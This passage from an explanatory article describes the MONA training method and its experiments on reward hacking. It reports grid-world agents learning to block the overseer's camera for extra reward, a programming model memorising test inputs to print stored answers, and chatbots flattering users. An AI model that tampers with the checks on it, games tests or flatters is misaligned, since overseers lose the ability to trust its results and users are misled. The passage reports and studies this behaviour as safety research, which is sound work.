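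In another test, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could also block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.9 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 30 steps would earn 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended.

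When the researchers added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, it could still succeed without blocking the camera at some planning distance. But planning further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera, so designers would have to choose this distance carefully.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still recognise the test inputs and print stored answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in a single reply. One proposed remedy for flattery is to show raters a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the advice. That could expose a comforting lie, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that judging actions by their outcomes can bring back cheating that takes several steps, as it did in one of their experiments.

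MONA deliberately limits the agent to ideas that an overseer can appreciate in advance. This conflicts directly with Silver and Sutton's plan, in which someone judges a recipe after eating the cake. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never learn to play that move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

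In Go, that would be a pure loss, because the score is exact and a surprising move that wins is good. When the reward is flawed, a surprising plan that scores well may be a discovery or a way to cheat, and people may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could still produce superhuman systems, partly because recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one. In January 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify its drawbacks.

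Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He thinks powerful AI will probably need long-term goals. He also notes that Silver and Sutton welcomed strategies that people don't understand, while Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind treated such strategies as a danger.

The chess study suggests a way for overseers to reject fewer of an AI's good ideas. Before studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose its move in only a quarter of the puzzles, so an overseer who approved only the moves the grandmasters chose would have rejected most of its best ideas. After studying, they chose its move almost half the time, and they praised several of its other moves after seeing the explanations. If people can learn from a system as it improves, they can approve more of what it does without trusting results they don't understand. But this would be slow, and the grandmasters were among the best players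 in the world, studying a game with exact rules. Nobody has yet shown that it would work for an AI that runs a company or designs a drug.
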